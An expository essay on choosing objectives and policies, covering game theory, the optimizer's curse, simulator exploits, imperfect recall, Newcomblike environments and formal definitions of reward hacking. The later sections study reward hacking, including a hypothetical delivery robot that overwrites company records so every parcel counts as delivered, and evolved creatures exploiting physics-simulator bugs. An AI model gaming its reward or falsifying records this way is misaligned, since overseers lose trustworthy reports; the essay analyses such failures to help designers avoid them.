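| | South saves | South pumps |
|---|---|---|
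| North saves | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| North pumps | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If South saves, North earns 4 by pumping and 3 by saving. If South pumps, North earns 1 by pumping and nothing by saving. Pumping is better for North either way, and the same is true for South, so neither farm makes a mistake by its own objective when it pumps. But when both pump, they earn 1 each, although they would have earned 3 each if both had saved. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

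A *best response* is an action that gives a decision-maker the highest return, given what the others are doing. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of actions in which everyone is playing a best response, so nobody can gain by changing only their own action. In this game, the only equilibrium is for both farms to pump. That outcome is not on the Pareto front, because both farms prefer the outcome in which both save.

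Some researchers treat one designer's goals as rival players and use the equilibrium to set the trade-off. Hayes and colleagues reject this method, partly because the equilibrium can be worse for every goal, as it is here for both farms. They also point out that an equilibrium does not account for how much each goal matters to the user.

A game may have more than one equilibrium. Suppose two delivery firms each earn 5 if both use the new depot, 3 if both use the old one and nothing if they use different depots. Both using the new depot is an equilibrium, and so is both using the old one, because in either case a firm that switches alone earns nothing. Koenig and colleagues note that games in which the players' interests partly overlap generally lack a unique solution. Games between two players with exactly opposite interests are simpler, because each player can maximise the return it is guaranteed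 whatever the other does.

A *social welfare function* ranks the outcomes for everyone together. Three common versions use the sum of the individual returns, their product or the return of the worst-off person. In the well game, all three rank mutual saving first. They can disagree about how to share the water in a way that neither farm can improve without hurting the other:

| Division (North, South) | Sum | Product | Worst-off |
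|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 1 | **11** | 10 | 1 |
| 6, 4 | 10 | **24** | 4 |
| 4.5, 4.5 | 9 | 20.25 | **4.5** |

These are the earlier scalarisations, applied to people instead of goals. Kloumann and Tygert (2020) argue in *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective* that choosing a point on the Pareto front is exactly the question of fairness, so finding the front does not answer it.

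The sum and the worst-off rule also require someone to compare the farms' returns on a common scale. If South's returns count double because it is much poorer, the divisions become (10, 2), (6, 8) and (4.5, 9). Both rules now choose the middle division, which the product chose before and still chooses. The product doesn't depend on this scaling, but it does depend on where each farm's zero is. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed measuring each person's gain from what they would get if they failed to agree.

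### Private objectives for members of a group

A designer who controls the members of a group, such as the routers in a network, can choose what each of them maximises. In *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999) start with a system-wide objective $G$ and derive a private objective for each member. They call a system *factored* when any change made by one member alone raises that member's private objective if and only if it raises $G$.

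The simplest factored system gives everyone $G$ itself. A second method gives each member the difference that its own action makes:

$$D_i(z) = G(z) - G(z_{-i}, c)$$

Here $z$ is everyone's actions, $z_{-i}$ is the actions of everyone except member $i$, and $c$ is a fixed action that replaces $i$'s own. Member $i$ cannot affect the second term, so any change in its action changes $D_i$ and $G$ by the same amount. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* shows that this holds for any $c$. Wolpert and colleagues call $D_i$ the *wonderful life utility*, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what the world would be like if he had never existed.

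For the two farms, let $G$ be their total profit and let the fixed action be saving. The calculation for North is:

| | $G$ as it happened | $G$ if North had saved | North's private objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| North saves, South saves | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| North pumps, South saves | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| North saves, South pumps | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| North pumps, South pumps | 2 | 4 | −2 |

Pumping now costs North 2 whatever South does, and the same calculation applies to South. So saving is each farm's best response, and the equilibrium has the highest total profit.

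In some games, a factored system can settle where $G$ is below its maximum. Wolpert (2003), in *Theory of Collective Intelligence*, proves that such a system is in equilibrium exactly when no member can raise $G$ by changing its own action alone. Two members might still be able to raise it by changing their actions together. The delivery firms' combined profit is 6 when both use the old depot, 10 when both use the new one, and zero when they use different depots. Even with private objectives derived from the total, both could stay at the old depot.

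In large groups, the difference also gives each member a clearer signal than $G$ does. Wolpert and colleagues tested this in a simulation where, each week, 168 learning agents each chose one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night with $y$ visitors added $y\,e^{-y/6}$ to $G$, an amount that peaks at six visitors. The researchers compared three private rewards: an equal share of the night's value, the whole of $G$, and the difference. In a typical run, the average value of $G$ after 2,000 weeks was 3.25 with equal shares, 6.01 with the whole of $G$, and 13.05 with the difference.

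Agents rewarded with $G$ eventually reached the optimum too, but they needed about 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as agents rewarded with the difference. When one agent changes its night, the other 167 are also changing theirs, so the effect of its own choice on the total is hard to isolate.

$G$ is highest when six agents attend on each of six nights and the remaining 132 attend on the seventh. With equal shares, the agents spread out evenly, with about 24 on each night. If we measure each agent's enjoyment by an equal share of the night's value, an agent gets 0.37 on a six-person night, 0.018 on a 24-person night and almost nothing on the 132-person night. By this measure, 132 of the 168 agents are worse off when $G$ is maximised than under the even spread.

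This doesn't matter if the agents are routers, to which Wolpert and colleagues had also applied the method. If the agents were people, a designer who cared most about the worst-off would choose the even spread, and would have to replace $G$ before deriving anyone's private objective from it.

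## The simulator, the information and the policies compared

A designer can choose the right objective and still get the wrong policy, because an algorithm finds whatever policy scores best in the simulator. Suppose a courier company wants its robots to deliver quickly, and its simulated town is correct for 99 streets out of 100 but shows one flight of steps as a ramp. A robot that drove around at random would seldom reach the steps. An algorithm that minimises delivery time will send robots there whenever the "ramp" is a shortcut, and they will get stuck in the real town.

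### The best-looking of ten plans

A simulator can mislead even without a mistake of that kind. If the designer estimates each plan's value from a limited number of random runs, every estimate has some error, and the plan with the highest estimate is likely to be one that had lucky runs. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

Suppose ten plans are equally good, with a true value of zero, and each estimate is right on average with a standard error of 1. The highest of the ten estimates is then about 1.54 on average, so a designer who picks the winner should expect to lose that much when the real results come in. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reprints Smith and Winkler's figures, which assume independent errors that follow a bell curve:

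| Equally good plans compared | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average overestimate of the winner | 0 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.03 | 1.16 | 1.54 |

The overestimate is proportional to the standard error. With a standard error of 5 seconds in the mean wait at a junction, the best-looking of ten equally good signal plans would seem about 7.7 seconds better than it is. The overestimate also keeps growing, though slowly, with the number of policies compared, and is about 4.9 standard errors for a million equally good policies with independent errors.

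The proof takes one line. Let $w$ be the plan with the highest estimate and $b$ the plan that is truly best, and write $\hat v$ for an estimate and $v$ for a true value. Then

$$\hat v_w - v_w \;\ge\; \hat v_w - v_b \;\ge\; \hat v_b - v_b$$

The left inequality holds because no plan has a higher true value than $b$, and the right one holds because no plan has a higher estimate than $w$. The last term averages zero because the estimate for any fixed plan is right on average. The winner's overestimate therefore averages zero or more.

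The overestimate is largest when the plans are equally good. If three plans have true values one standard error apart, the winner's estimate is 0.54 standard errors too high on average, and the winner is the best plan 73% of the time. With gaps of two standard errors, the figures are 0.21 and 92%. Smith and Winkler first published overestimates of 0.22 and 0.05 for these two cases, and their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) attributes the mistake to an error in their simulation model.

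Errors that all the plans share do less harm, because they move every estimate in the same direction. An engineer can arrange this by testing every signal plan on the same simulated mornings. The engineer can also run the winner again on new random mornings and trust only the new figure. *Valuing Winners* (2026) compares several corrections of this type. Cross-fitting, which selects a winner on one part of the data and values it on another, did best when the options were similar, while resampling methods often had low error when the differences were moderate. New runs don't help with the steps that look like a ramp, though, because every run in that simulator contains the same ramp.

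Smith and Winkler propose treating estimates sceptically. Suppose that before the test, the designer expected the plans' values to average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. An estimate of 3 with a standard error of 2 should then shrink to a fifth of its size, 0.6, while an estimate of 2 with a standard error of 1 should shrink only by half, to 1. The plan with the lower raw estimate is therefore the better choice. If the prior expectations are right, the chosen plan's adjusted estimate is correct on average.

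Ben-Haim asks where those prior probabilities would come from. He suggests setting a minimum acceptable value and choosing the plan whose estimate could be off by the most, measured in units of its own error, before the plan's value fell below that minimum. If the minimum is 0.5, the plan estimated at 3 can be off by $(3-0.5)/2 = 1.25$ units and the plan estimated at 2 by $(2-0.5)/1 = 1.5$, so the designer chooses the second. If the minimum is 1.5, the designer chooses the first. This method avoids the need for a prior, but the designer has to justify the minimum.

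### When search finds a fault in the physics

Luck averages out over many runs, but a fault in the simulator is present in every run, and a search algorithm can find a policy that exploits it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes by Joel Lehman and many other researchers, describes several cases. The researchers used evolutionary algorithms, which keep the highest-scoring candidates, change them at random and test them again.

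In one case, simulated creatures evolved to move. The simulator calculated their motion with Euler's method, which advances time in small steps and treats speed and force as constant within each step. This worked well for ordinary movement, but the errors built up when bodies moved fast. Some creatures gained energy from these errors by rapidly twitching small body parts.

The arithmetic for a weight on a frictionless spring shows why twitching helps. If the weight oscillates at frequency $\omega$ (in radians per second) and each time step lasts $h$ seconds, Euler's method multiplies the weight's energy at every step by

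$$1 + (\omega h)^2$$

when it should leave the energy unchanged. With $\omega h = 0.01$, the energy grows by about 10% over 1,000 steps, which a researcher might not notice. A weight that oscillates ten times as fast has $\omega h = 0.1$, and its energy grows about 21,000-fold.

In another case, the simulator chose the length of its time step with a rule of thumb that depended on the creature's body. Creatures evolved bodies of only a few cells, which gave them a long and imprecise time step. Their lowest cells could then sink into the ground between one step and the next, and the force with which the simulator pushed them out again drove them along. After researchers repaired faults like these, evolution found ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics. The researchers had wanted fast movement and had rewarded fast movement, so the fault was in the simulator and not in the reward. (A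 reward can also be wrong, which is a separate problem.)

Repairing one fault at a time works when somebody can see the odd behaviour and the simulator is a program that people wrote. Many simulators today are neural networks trained on recorded data to predict the next state. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, argue that average accuracy is the wrong target for such a simulator. They bound how far its errors can shift a policy's return. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, no return can exceed 100, but the bound permits a shift of 10 from an error of one in a thousand in the next-state probabilities.

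They propose choosing the simulator $\hat M$ whose largest error about any policy's value is as small as possible:

$$\min_{\hat M} \max_{\pi} \big|V_\pi(M) - V_\pi(\hat M)\big|$$

where $M$ is the real system. A simulator can score perfectly by this standard and still be poor at prediction. If a television shows static in the corner of the robot's room, a simulator that ignores the static gets the picture wrong but the value of every policy right.

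Searching every policy for the largest error would be too slow, so Dann and colleagues use an algorithm that repeats three steps. First, a neural network called a critic learns to tell simulated next states from real ones, which shows where the simulator is least accurate. Second, a new policy is rewarded for reaching those places in the real system and collects data there. Third, the algorithm refits the simulator to the new data. Dann and colleagues prove that the simulator's largest error in estimating any policy's value is at most a constant times the highest return this error-seeking policy could earn. The guarantees for the finished simulator fail if the data never cover the states that an exploiting policy would visit.

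In five simulated control tasks, the method reduced prediction error in the hardest regions, such as those where a foot strikes the ground, by a factor of 1.55 to 2.2. Average error rose on one task, the pendulum, from 0.055 to 0.076. The comparison somewhat favors the method, because the ordinary simulator learned only from data that under-represented the hard regions, while the new one could collect more data there.

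A second test is more convincing. Dann and colleagues gave both methods a million steps in the "real" environment, then trained new policies entirely inside the learned simulators. Policies from the new simulators came close to the best possible return on all four tasks, while those from the ordinary simulators failed on three. However, the "real" environment was itself a physics simulator. The two methods also differed both in how they collected data and in how they fitted the simulator, so the result doesn't show how much each difference contributed.

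### When the designer cannot tell which simulator is right

Data may leave several simulators standing. Suppose a courier company has two, one with dry roads and one with icy roads, and three plans with the following expected returns. (How to treat risk within either simulator is a separate choice, already made in computing these scores.)

| Plan | Dry | Icy | Mean | Worst case | Largest regret |
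|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | **5** | 0 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | **4** | 6 |
| C | 7 | 2 | 4.5 | 2 | **3** |

A plan's *regret* is how much less it earns than the best plan in the same simulator. The best plan earns 10 on dry roads and 4 on icy ones, so the regrets are 0 and 4 for A, 6 and 0 for B, and 3 and 2 for C. *Minimax regret*, a rule the statistician Leonard Savage described in 1951, chooses the plan whose largest regret is smallest, which is C.

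Taking the mean assumes that the company can give each simulator a probability, here one half. If dry roads have probability $p$, plans A, B and C have mean scores of $10p$, $4$ and $2 + 5p$. A is best when $p$ is above 0.4, and B is best when it is below. All three tie at 0.4, so C is never the only best plan.

The worst-case objective needs no probabilities, but it assumes that the company should plan as if the least favourable simulator were the true one. The choice therefore depends heavily on which simulators are included. Adding a simulator of a flooded town in which B scores −1 and the other policies score 3 changes the worst-case choice from B to C, however unlikely the flood is.

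Minimax regret also needs no probabilities. It treats falling 3 points short of the best plan as equally bad on dry and icy roads. Adding a plan can change which of the existing plans is chosen, even if the new plan is not chosen. Suppose the company considers a plan D, with returns of 0 on dry roads and 9 on icy ones. The best icy return is now 9, which raises the largest regrets to 9 for A, 6 for B and 7 for C, while D's is 10. B therefore replaces C as the choice, even though D ranks last. The statistician Herman Chernoff objected to this property in 1954. His objection seems serious if nobody would ever use D, but less so if the managers will later have to explain why they didn't use it.

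### What the policy can observe

Even with the right simulator, "optimal" can mean either best for an observer who sees the full state or best given what the policy can observe. The junction controllers with and without a detector differed in this way, and the difference affects more than the score.

Suppose a robot must deliver a parcel that belongs either at the front desk or at the loading bay, with equal probability. It earns a reward of 10 for going to the right place and nothing for going to the wrong one. It can phone the office first to find out which is right, which subtracts 1 from its reward. An observer who sees the full state goes straight to the right place and earns 10. The robot earns 5 on average if it guesses and 9 if it phones.

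Phoning is the best action for the robot but never for the all-seeing observer, whichever place is right. Because a simulator holds the full state, a designer may be tempted to train the robot to copy an expert program that reads it. The expert never phones, so the robot would learn to go to one place or the other without asking. It would average 5, and the designer might blame the learning algorithm.

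No policy with the robot's information can close the remaining gap between 9 and 10, so the gap is not a fault in the robot's policy. A fair test compares that policy with the best policy that uses the same observations.

### Starting beliefs

The robot phones because it assigns the two places equal probability. If its probability for the front desk were 95%, going straight there would earn 9.5 on average, more than phoning would. It should phone only when that probability is between 10% and 90%. The best policy given the observations therefore depends on a *prior*, the probabilities that the designer or the program starts with.

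The computer scientist Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI, from 2000, is a hard test of whether enough experience makes the prior irrelevant. AIXI starts with a prior over every environment that a computer program could simulate, giving more weight to those with shorter programs. It then updates on what it observes and maximises expected discounted reward. The length of a program, and so the prior, depends on the programming language, or strictly on the choice of a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program.

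When the task is only to predict a sequence, the choice of language hardly matters, because it changes the bound on the number of wrong predictions only by a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that nothing similar holds for choosing actions. They assume rewards between 0 and 1. For any computable policy $\pi$, however foolish, and any small $\varepsilon > 0$, they construct a prior under which AIXI follows $\pi$ as long as it expects $\pi$ to earn more than $\varepsilon$.

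This *dogmatic prior* puts most of its weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows $\pi$, and gives zero reward forever after the first departure. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that environment has about 99% of the weight. Departing from $\pi$ is worth at most about 0.0099, so an agent that expects 0.05 from following $\pi$ will never depart from it, even if another policy would get 1. The agent cannot learn that its belief is wrong, because the punishing environment and the normal one look identical while it keeps following $\pi$. On a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, the agent could keep following a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than random guessing.

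Leike and Hutter also show that dominance doesn't help, because every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all environments that a program can simulate. For any policy and any proposed improvement on it, some environment gives a reward of 1 forever after if the agent follows the original policy at the first choice where the two differ, and 0 forever after if it doesn't.

It is hard to rule out the dogmatic prior as contrived. Leike and Hutter call the machines behind such priors unnatural, but no one has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. A definition could require a short translation to some reference machine, but we would still have to choose the reference machine.

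A better reply is to make the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one environment at random from its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were real. But to explore, the agent must sometimes take actions that it expects to be wasteful or dangerous. This is easier to accept in a simulator, where the designer can restart a robot that has driven into a river. Leike and Hutter also note an exception for a class of Markov decision processes in which no mistake is permanent. There, an agent that looks far enough ahead approaches the best possible value.

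### A driver who cannot remember

The set of policies can matter as much as the prior. In 1997 the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published a puzzle about a driver who plans his trip home before setting out. Leaving the motorway at the first junction is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. The driver cannot tell the junctions apart and won't remember whether he has already passed one.

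A fixed action must be the same at both junctions. Always leaving pays 0 and always continuing pays 1, so 1 is the best that a fixed action can earn. If he continues with probability $p$ each time, his expected payoff is

$$V(p) = 4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2$$

The slope, $4 - 6p$, is zero at $p = 2/3$, where the payoff is $4/3$. Randomising helps because it is the only way the driver can act differently at two junctions that look the same. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) studies a variant in which only the second exit counts as a success, where the best memoryless policy is to continue half the time. A driver with one reliable bit of memory would not need to randomise and would earn 4 on every trip.

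The puzzle begins when he reaches a junction. Over 300 trips, a driver who continues with probability 2/3 meets the first junction 300 times and the second about 200 times, so he thinks there is a 3/5 chance that he is at the first. Suppose he now considers continuing with a new probability $q$ at this junction and any later one. The expected payoff seems to be

$$\tfrac{3}{5}(4q - 3q^2) + \tfrac{2}{5}(4 - 3q)$$

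This is 1.6 at $q = 2/3$ but 1.8 at $q = 1/3$. He has learned nothing unexpected, yet he seems to have a reason to abandon his plan. If he used 1/3 at both junctions on every trip, he would average only 1.

Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied that the driver controls only his present action. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) takes the same approach. Suppose the driver will continue with probability 2/3 at any other junction. If he is at the first and continues, he can expect $\tfrac13 \times 4 + \tfrac23 \times 1 = 2$ from the second. He assigns probability 3/5 to being at the first, so continuing now is worth $\tfrac35 \times 2 + \tfrac25 \times 1 = 1.6$, and leaving now is worth $\tfrac35 \times 0 + \tfrac25 \times 4 = 1.6$. The two are equal, so he has no reason to change the plan.

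Another reply is that his decision settles what he does at both junctions, because he would reason the same way at each. Every trip reaches a junction, so he learns nothing from being at one about how the trip will end. His expected payoff is again $4q - 3q^2$, which is highest at $q = 2/3$.

*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) sets out both replies in general form. The version in which he controls only the present action belongs to *causal decision theory*, which counts only what an act causes. The version in which he decides for both junctions belongs to *evidential decision theory*, which also counts what the act is evidence for. Each theory needs its own way of assigning probabilities at the junction. The calculation that favoured 1/3 mixes the two theories by applying the new probability to a later junction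 but not to an earlier one where he would have reasoned identically. I think this is where the puzzle goes wrong.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that a plan that is best at the outset passes both tests at the junction, but a plan can pass and still be poor. In one of their games, a program faces two indistinguishable choices and earns 5 only if it goes left at one and right at the other. A program that always takes a third option earns nothing, yet it passes the causal test because changing a single choice can't earn the 5. Tossing a coin between left and right would earn 1.25 on average. Finding the best plan can also be hard. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) treats the general problem as maximising a polynomial, of which $4p - 3p^2$ is a very small example, and Tewolde and colleagues prove that no efficient method works for all such problems unless some widely believed conjectures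 in computer science are false.

Some responses question the set-up instead. *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (2025) distinguishes the driver's story from Piccione and Rubinstein's formal model of it, and argues that the story is compatible with a theory that doesn't use their model. *The Absent-Minded Driver Problem Redux* (2017) reports that varying the probability between successive choices does better than keeping it fixed. This is true, but it requires some way of treating the two junctions differently. That enlarges the set of policies and doesn't change the answer to the original problem.

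Programs can be in the driver's position for ordinary reasons. Tewolde and colleagues mention a recommendation system whose copies run on many phones without communicating. If every copy follows the same fixed rule, every user sees the same content and the company learns little, so the copies should randomise.

### Simulators that predict the agent

The driver's payoff depended only on what he did, but in some simulators the payoff also depends on what the policy would have done. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) defines a *Newcomblike decision process* as a Markov decision process in which the next state and the reward may depend directly on the policy as well as on the action.

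The name comes from a puzzle by the physicist William Newcomb. A person may take either a closed box or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the person would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever the closed box holds, but people predicted to take only the closed box leave with much more money.

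Bell and colleagues use smaller payoffs and let the predictor respond to the policy's probabilities. If the policy takes only the closed box with probability $x$, that box contains 10 with probability $x$. The open box always contains 5.

| Probability of taking one box | Average from taking one | Average from taking both | Average for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
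| 1 | 10 | 15 | **10** |

With the policy held fixed, taking both boxes is the better act by 5 in every row. But the policy's average is $5 + 5x$, so the best policy always takes one box.

This affects ordinary learning algorithms. Many of them, such as Q-learning, choose the action with the highest estimated value more and more often as they learn. Bell and colleagues prove that if such an algorithm keeps trying every action and settles on a policy, that policy must be *ratifiable*, which means that each action it takes is best given that the agent follows that policy. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy takes both boxes, so the algorithm can settle only on a policy that earns 5 on average, although 10 was available. An algorithm that stops exploring early may keep taking one box because it never learns what taking both would earn.

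Sometimes the algorithm can't settle on any policy. Suppose an agent chooses between two cities and earns 10 if it goes to a different one from a pursuer who predicts its policy. If the agent goes to one city with probability $x$, it earns $20x(1-x)$ on average, which peaks at 5 when $x$ is one half. A common type of learner always favours the action with the higher current estimate, apart from a little random exploration, so it cannot settle on an even split.

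Philosophers still disagree about whether a person in front of the boxes should take one or both. Causal decision theorists usually recommend both, since the choice cannot change what is already in the closed box, while evidential decision theorists usually recommend one. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) maintains that neither theory captures the causal structure correctly. The question is easier for a designer, who chooses the policy before the predictor runs. That choice affects what goes into the box, so the designer should compare policies by their average returns. This doesn't settle what the person should do, because they arrive after the prediction.

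Bell and colleagues give a more realistic case. A company could test careful and aggressive driving by having each of its self-driving cars choose between them at random every morning. Other drivers wouldn't know the day's choice, so they would treat both kinds of car alike, and careful driving would probably win. But once all the company's cars drive carefully, other drivers learn that they can cut in front of these cars, and the cars' journeys take longer. A simulator whose drivers never adapt would leave out this effect, just as the test does.

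In some environments, what happens depends on more than the policy. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes simulators that keep a copy of the agent's program and run it on histories that never happened. One of them computes what the agent would have done if all its earlier rewards had been zero. Two programs can behave identically on the real history but differently on the invented one, so here the designer has to compare whole programs.

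### The best program for a machine

There is also a more ordinary reason to compare programs, which is that computing an answer takes time. No computer can run AIXI exactly, and even a computable optimum is useless to a robot that needs an answer before the lights change. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed judging the program on the machine that will run it. If $L_H$ is the set of programs that machine $H$ can run, a *bounded-optimal* program is

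$$\ell^* \in \arg\max_{\ell \in L_H} V(\ell, H, E)$$

where $V$ is the expected score when $H$ runs the program $\ell$ on tasks from the distribution $E$.

Suppose a robot earns 10 points for a delivery if it takes a good route and nothing if it takes a bad one, and loses 1 point for each second of computing. A thorough search takes 8 seconds and always finds a good route, so it scores 2. A quick rule takes 1 second. It finds a good route in new towns, which account for 60% of deliveries, and a bad one in old towns, so it averages $6 - 1 = 5$. The quick rule is the better program, even though it sometimes picks a route that a longer search would have ruled out. Bounded optimality judges the program over all its tasks and doesn't require every action to be the best one.

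This definition has an important advantage over perfect rationality, because a real machine can run the program that wins. The main objection is that someone must still choose the machine and task distribution, and that choice determines which program wins. On a computer four times as fast, the search takes 2 seconds and scores 8, while the quick rule scores 5.75, so the search wins. On the original computer, the search also wins if fewer than 30% of deliveries are in new towns.

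Russell and Subramanian also defined a looser standard. A program meets it if, when run on a machine faster by some constant factor, it does at least as well on all sufficiently hard tasks as the best program does on the original machine. This is useful for theory because small differences in hardware no longer matter. It is less useful to a company with a fixed computer. In the courier example, the search on the faster machine easily beats the quick rule on the original one, but the search scores only 2 on the original machine.

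Under the looser standard, the choice of rule still depends on the task distribution. If a company draws its test deliveries from last year's records, and most of those were in new towns, it will choose the quick rule. That choice may be wrong once the company opens a depot in an old town.

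## The difference between an objective and a proxy

A courier company cares about next year's results, but when it tests its programs on last year's deliveries, it optimises last year's results as a proxy. Nearly every proxy is imperfect, so a useful definition of failure has to identify the imperfections that matter, and researchers have used different criteria for this.

In the formulas below, $r^*$ is the true reward, $\hat r$ is the proxy reward, and $J_r(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ when the reward is $r$.

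### Three definitions on one example

Suppose the company scores its robot by the number of parcels the robot marks as delivered each hour. The company wants a good parcel service, which it would rate from 0 to 100. Its human couriers mostly hand parcels over in person, but spend 1% of their hours on a shortcut.

| Activity | Share of couriers' hours | Proxy (parcels marked delivered) | True score |
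|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting at the depot | 20% | 0 | 50 |
| Handing parcels over | 79% | 10 | 60 |
| Shortcut | 1% | 20 | 59, 55 or 5 |

The shortcut's true score depends on what the shortcut is. Leaving parcels on doorsteps scores 59, because a few get wet. Leaving them at the street corner scores 55. Overwriting the company's records so that every parcel counts as delivered scores 5, because nobody can find anything afterwards. The proxy score is 20 in each case, so a robot that maximises the proxy always takes the shortcut.

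Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a pair of reward functions *hackable* if the set of policies contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_{\hat r}(\pi') > J_{\hat r}(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J_{r^*}(\pi') < J_{r^*}(\pi)$$

Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the proxy and lowers the true return. Each of the three shortcuts makes the pair hackable, since it has a higher proxy score and a lower true score than handing parcels over. The doorstep shortcut lowers the true score by only one point, but the definition doesn't depend on the size of the loss.

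*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines proxies and reward hacking relative to a reference policy, here that of the human couriers. A reward is a proxy only if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. A policy optimised for the proxy is reward hacking if its true return is lower than the reference policy's. In the example, the correlation is 0.96 for doorsteps, 0.93 for street corners and 0.35 for overwritten records, so all three qualify as proxies. The couriers' true return averages about 58, and the robot that leaves parcels on doorsteps exceeds it, so only the other two robots are reward hacking.

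The correlation requirement excludes a reward such as $-r^*$. Optimising $-r^*$ would certainly give bad results, but nobody would choose it as a proxy for $r^*$. By contrast, the definition of Skalse and colleagues counts the pair $r^*$ and $-r^*$ as hackable.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* sets a much lower standard for the agent. It defines *contemporary value* as the best average result of a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the designer's wishes, and *primordial value* as the best average result of a highly capable agent whose reward function contains no such information. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold. The analyst sets the threshold between the two values, at least half a standard deviation above the primordial value. For example, an untrained robot might roll around the depot and leave the service at 50, while a very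 capable robot with an arbitrary goal might ruin it and score 0. With the threshold at 25, only overwriting the records is catastrophic.

| Shortcut | True score | Hackable pair | Worse than the couriers | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doorstep | 59 | yes | no | no |
| Street corner | 55 | yes | yes | no |
| Overwritten records | 5 | yes | yes | yes |

A comparison with a reference policy depends on how good that policy is. If the couriers waited for 80% of their hours and handed parcels over for 19%, they would average about 52, and the robot that uses street corners would count as an improvement. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes this objection and adds that a single reference point isn't enough to distinguish a slight loss from a disaster.

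They also revise the baselines in their own earlier paper. What a capable agent with an unrelated goal would achieve is hard to know, so a definition shouldn't rest on it. Their new upper baseline is the value $V^{\varnothing}$ if nobody deploys an agent. The lower one, the *orthogonal value* $V^{\perp}$, is the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences, drawn from the probability distribution with the shortest computer program. In the game Minecraft, that might mean filling every cell of the world at random, which would leave no trace of a city that players had built. Performance $V$ is $\eta$-catastrophic if

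$$V \le \eta V^{\perp} + (1-\eta)V^{\varnothing}$$

If the service scores 50 as it runs today and would score 0 with parcels and records scattered at random, a score of 5 is 0.9-catastrophic, because it is 90% of the way from 50 to 0. This definition is the most informative for someone deciding whether to worry, but it takes the most judgement to apply. For example, the shortest program depends on the programming language. Marklund and his co-authors expect all common languages to give similar answers, but they have only an informal argument.

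### What a correlation guarantees

A correlation with the true reward does give some protection, as long as the new policy stays close to the old one. Let $\pi_0$ be the reference policy, $\rho$ the correlation under it, and $\sigma_{r^*}$ and $\sigma_{\hat r}$ the standard deviations of the two rewards. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$\frac{J_{r^*}(\pi) - J_{r^*}(\pi_0)}{\sigma_{r^*}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J_{\hat r}(\pi_0)}{\sigma_{\hat r}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

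for any policy that does only things the reference policy sometimes does. (The returns here are averages per step.) The left side is the true improvement. On the right, the gain in the proxy counts in favour of the policy, and a penalty grows with $\chi^2$, which measures how far its behaviour has moved. To compute $\chi^2$, divide the policy's share of time on each activity by the reference policy's share, average these ratios over the new policy's time, and subtract 1.

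With the street-corner shortcut, a robot that always hands parcels over has $\chi^2 = 1/0.79 - 1 = 0.27$. The formula guarantees that it beats the couriers by at least 1.2 points, and it actually beats them by about 2. A robot that always takes the shortcut has $\chi^2 = 1/0.01 - 1 = 99$. Its proxy gain is six times as large, but the penalty exceeds that gain, so the formula guarantees only that it does at most 3.0 points worse than the couriers, and it actually does 2.95 points worse.

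If the shortcut is to overwrite records, the correlation falls to 0.35, and the formula no longer guarantees any improvement, even for handing parcels over. To use the guarantee, a designer must therefore know the correlation, which requires scoring at least a sample of ordinary behaviour by the true reward.

### Why almost every pair is hackable

Simplifying a reward looks harmless if the simpler version never reverses the original order. Suppose a robot can spend its time at three places, A, B and C, with true rewards of 10, 4 and 1. The designer simplifies these to a proxy of 1, 1 and 0. If the robot must choose one place and stay there, the proxy doesn't distinguish A from B, but it never ranks a worse place above a better one.

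The rounding becomes hackable when the robot may randomise. A coin toss between A and C has a higher true value than staying at B (5.5 against 4) but a lower proxy value (0.5 against 1). Skalse and colleagues introduce their main theorem with a similar example, in which the true reward is a bell curve and the proxy is a step function.

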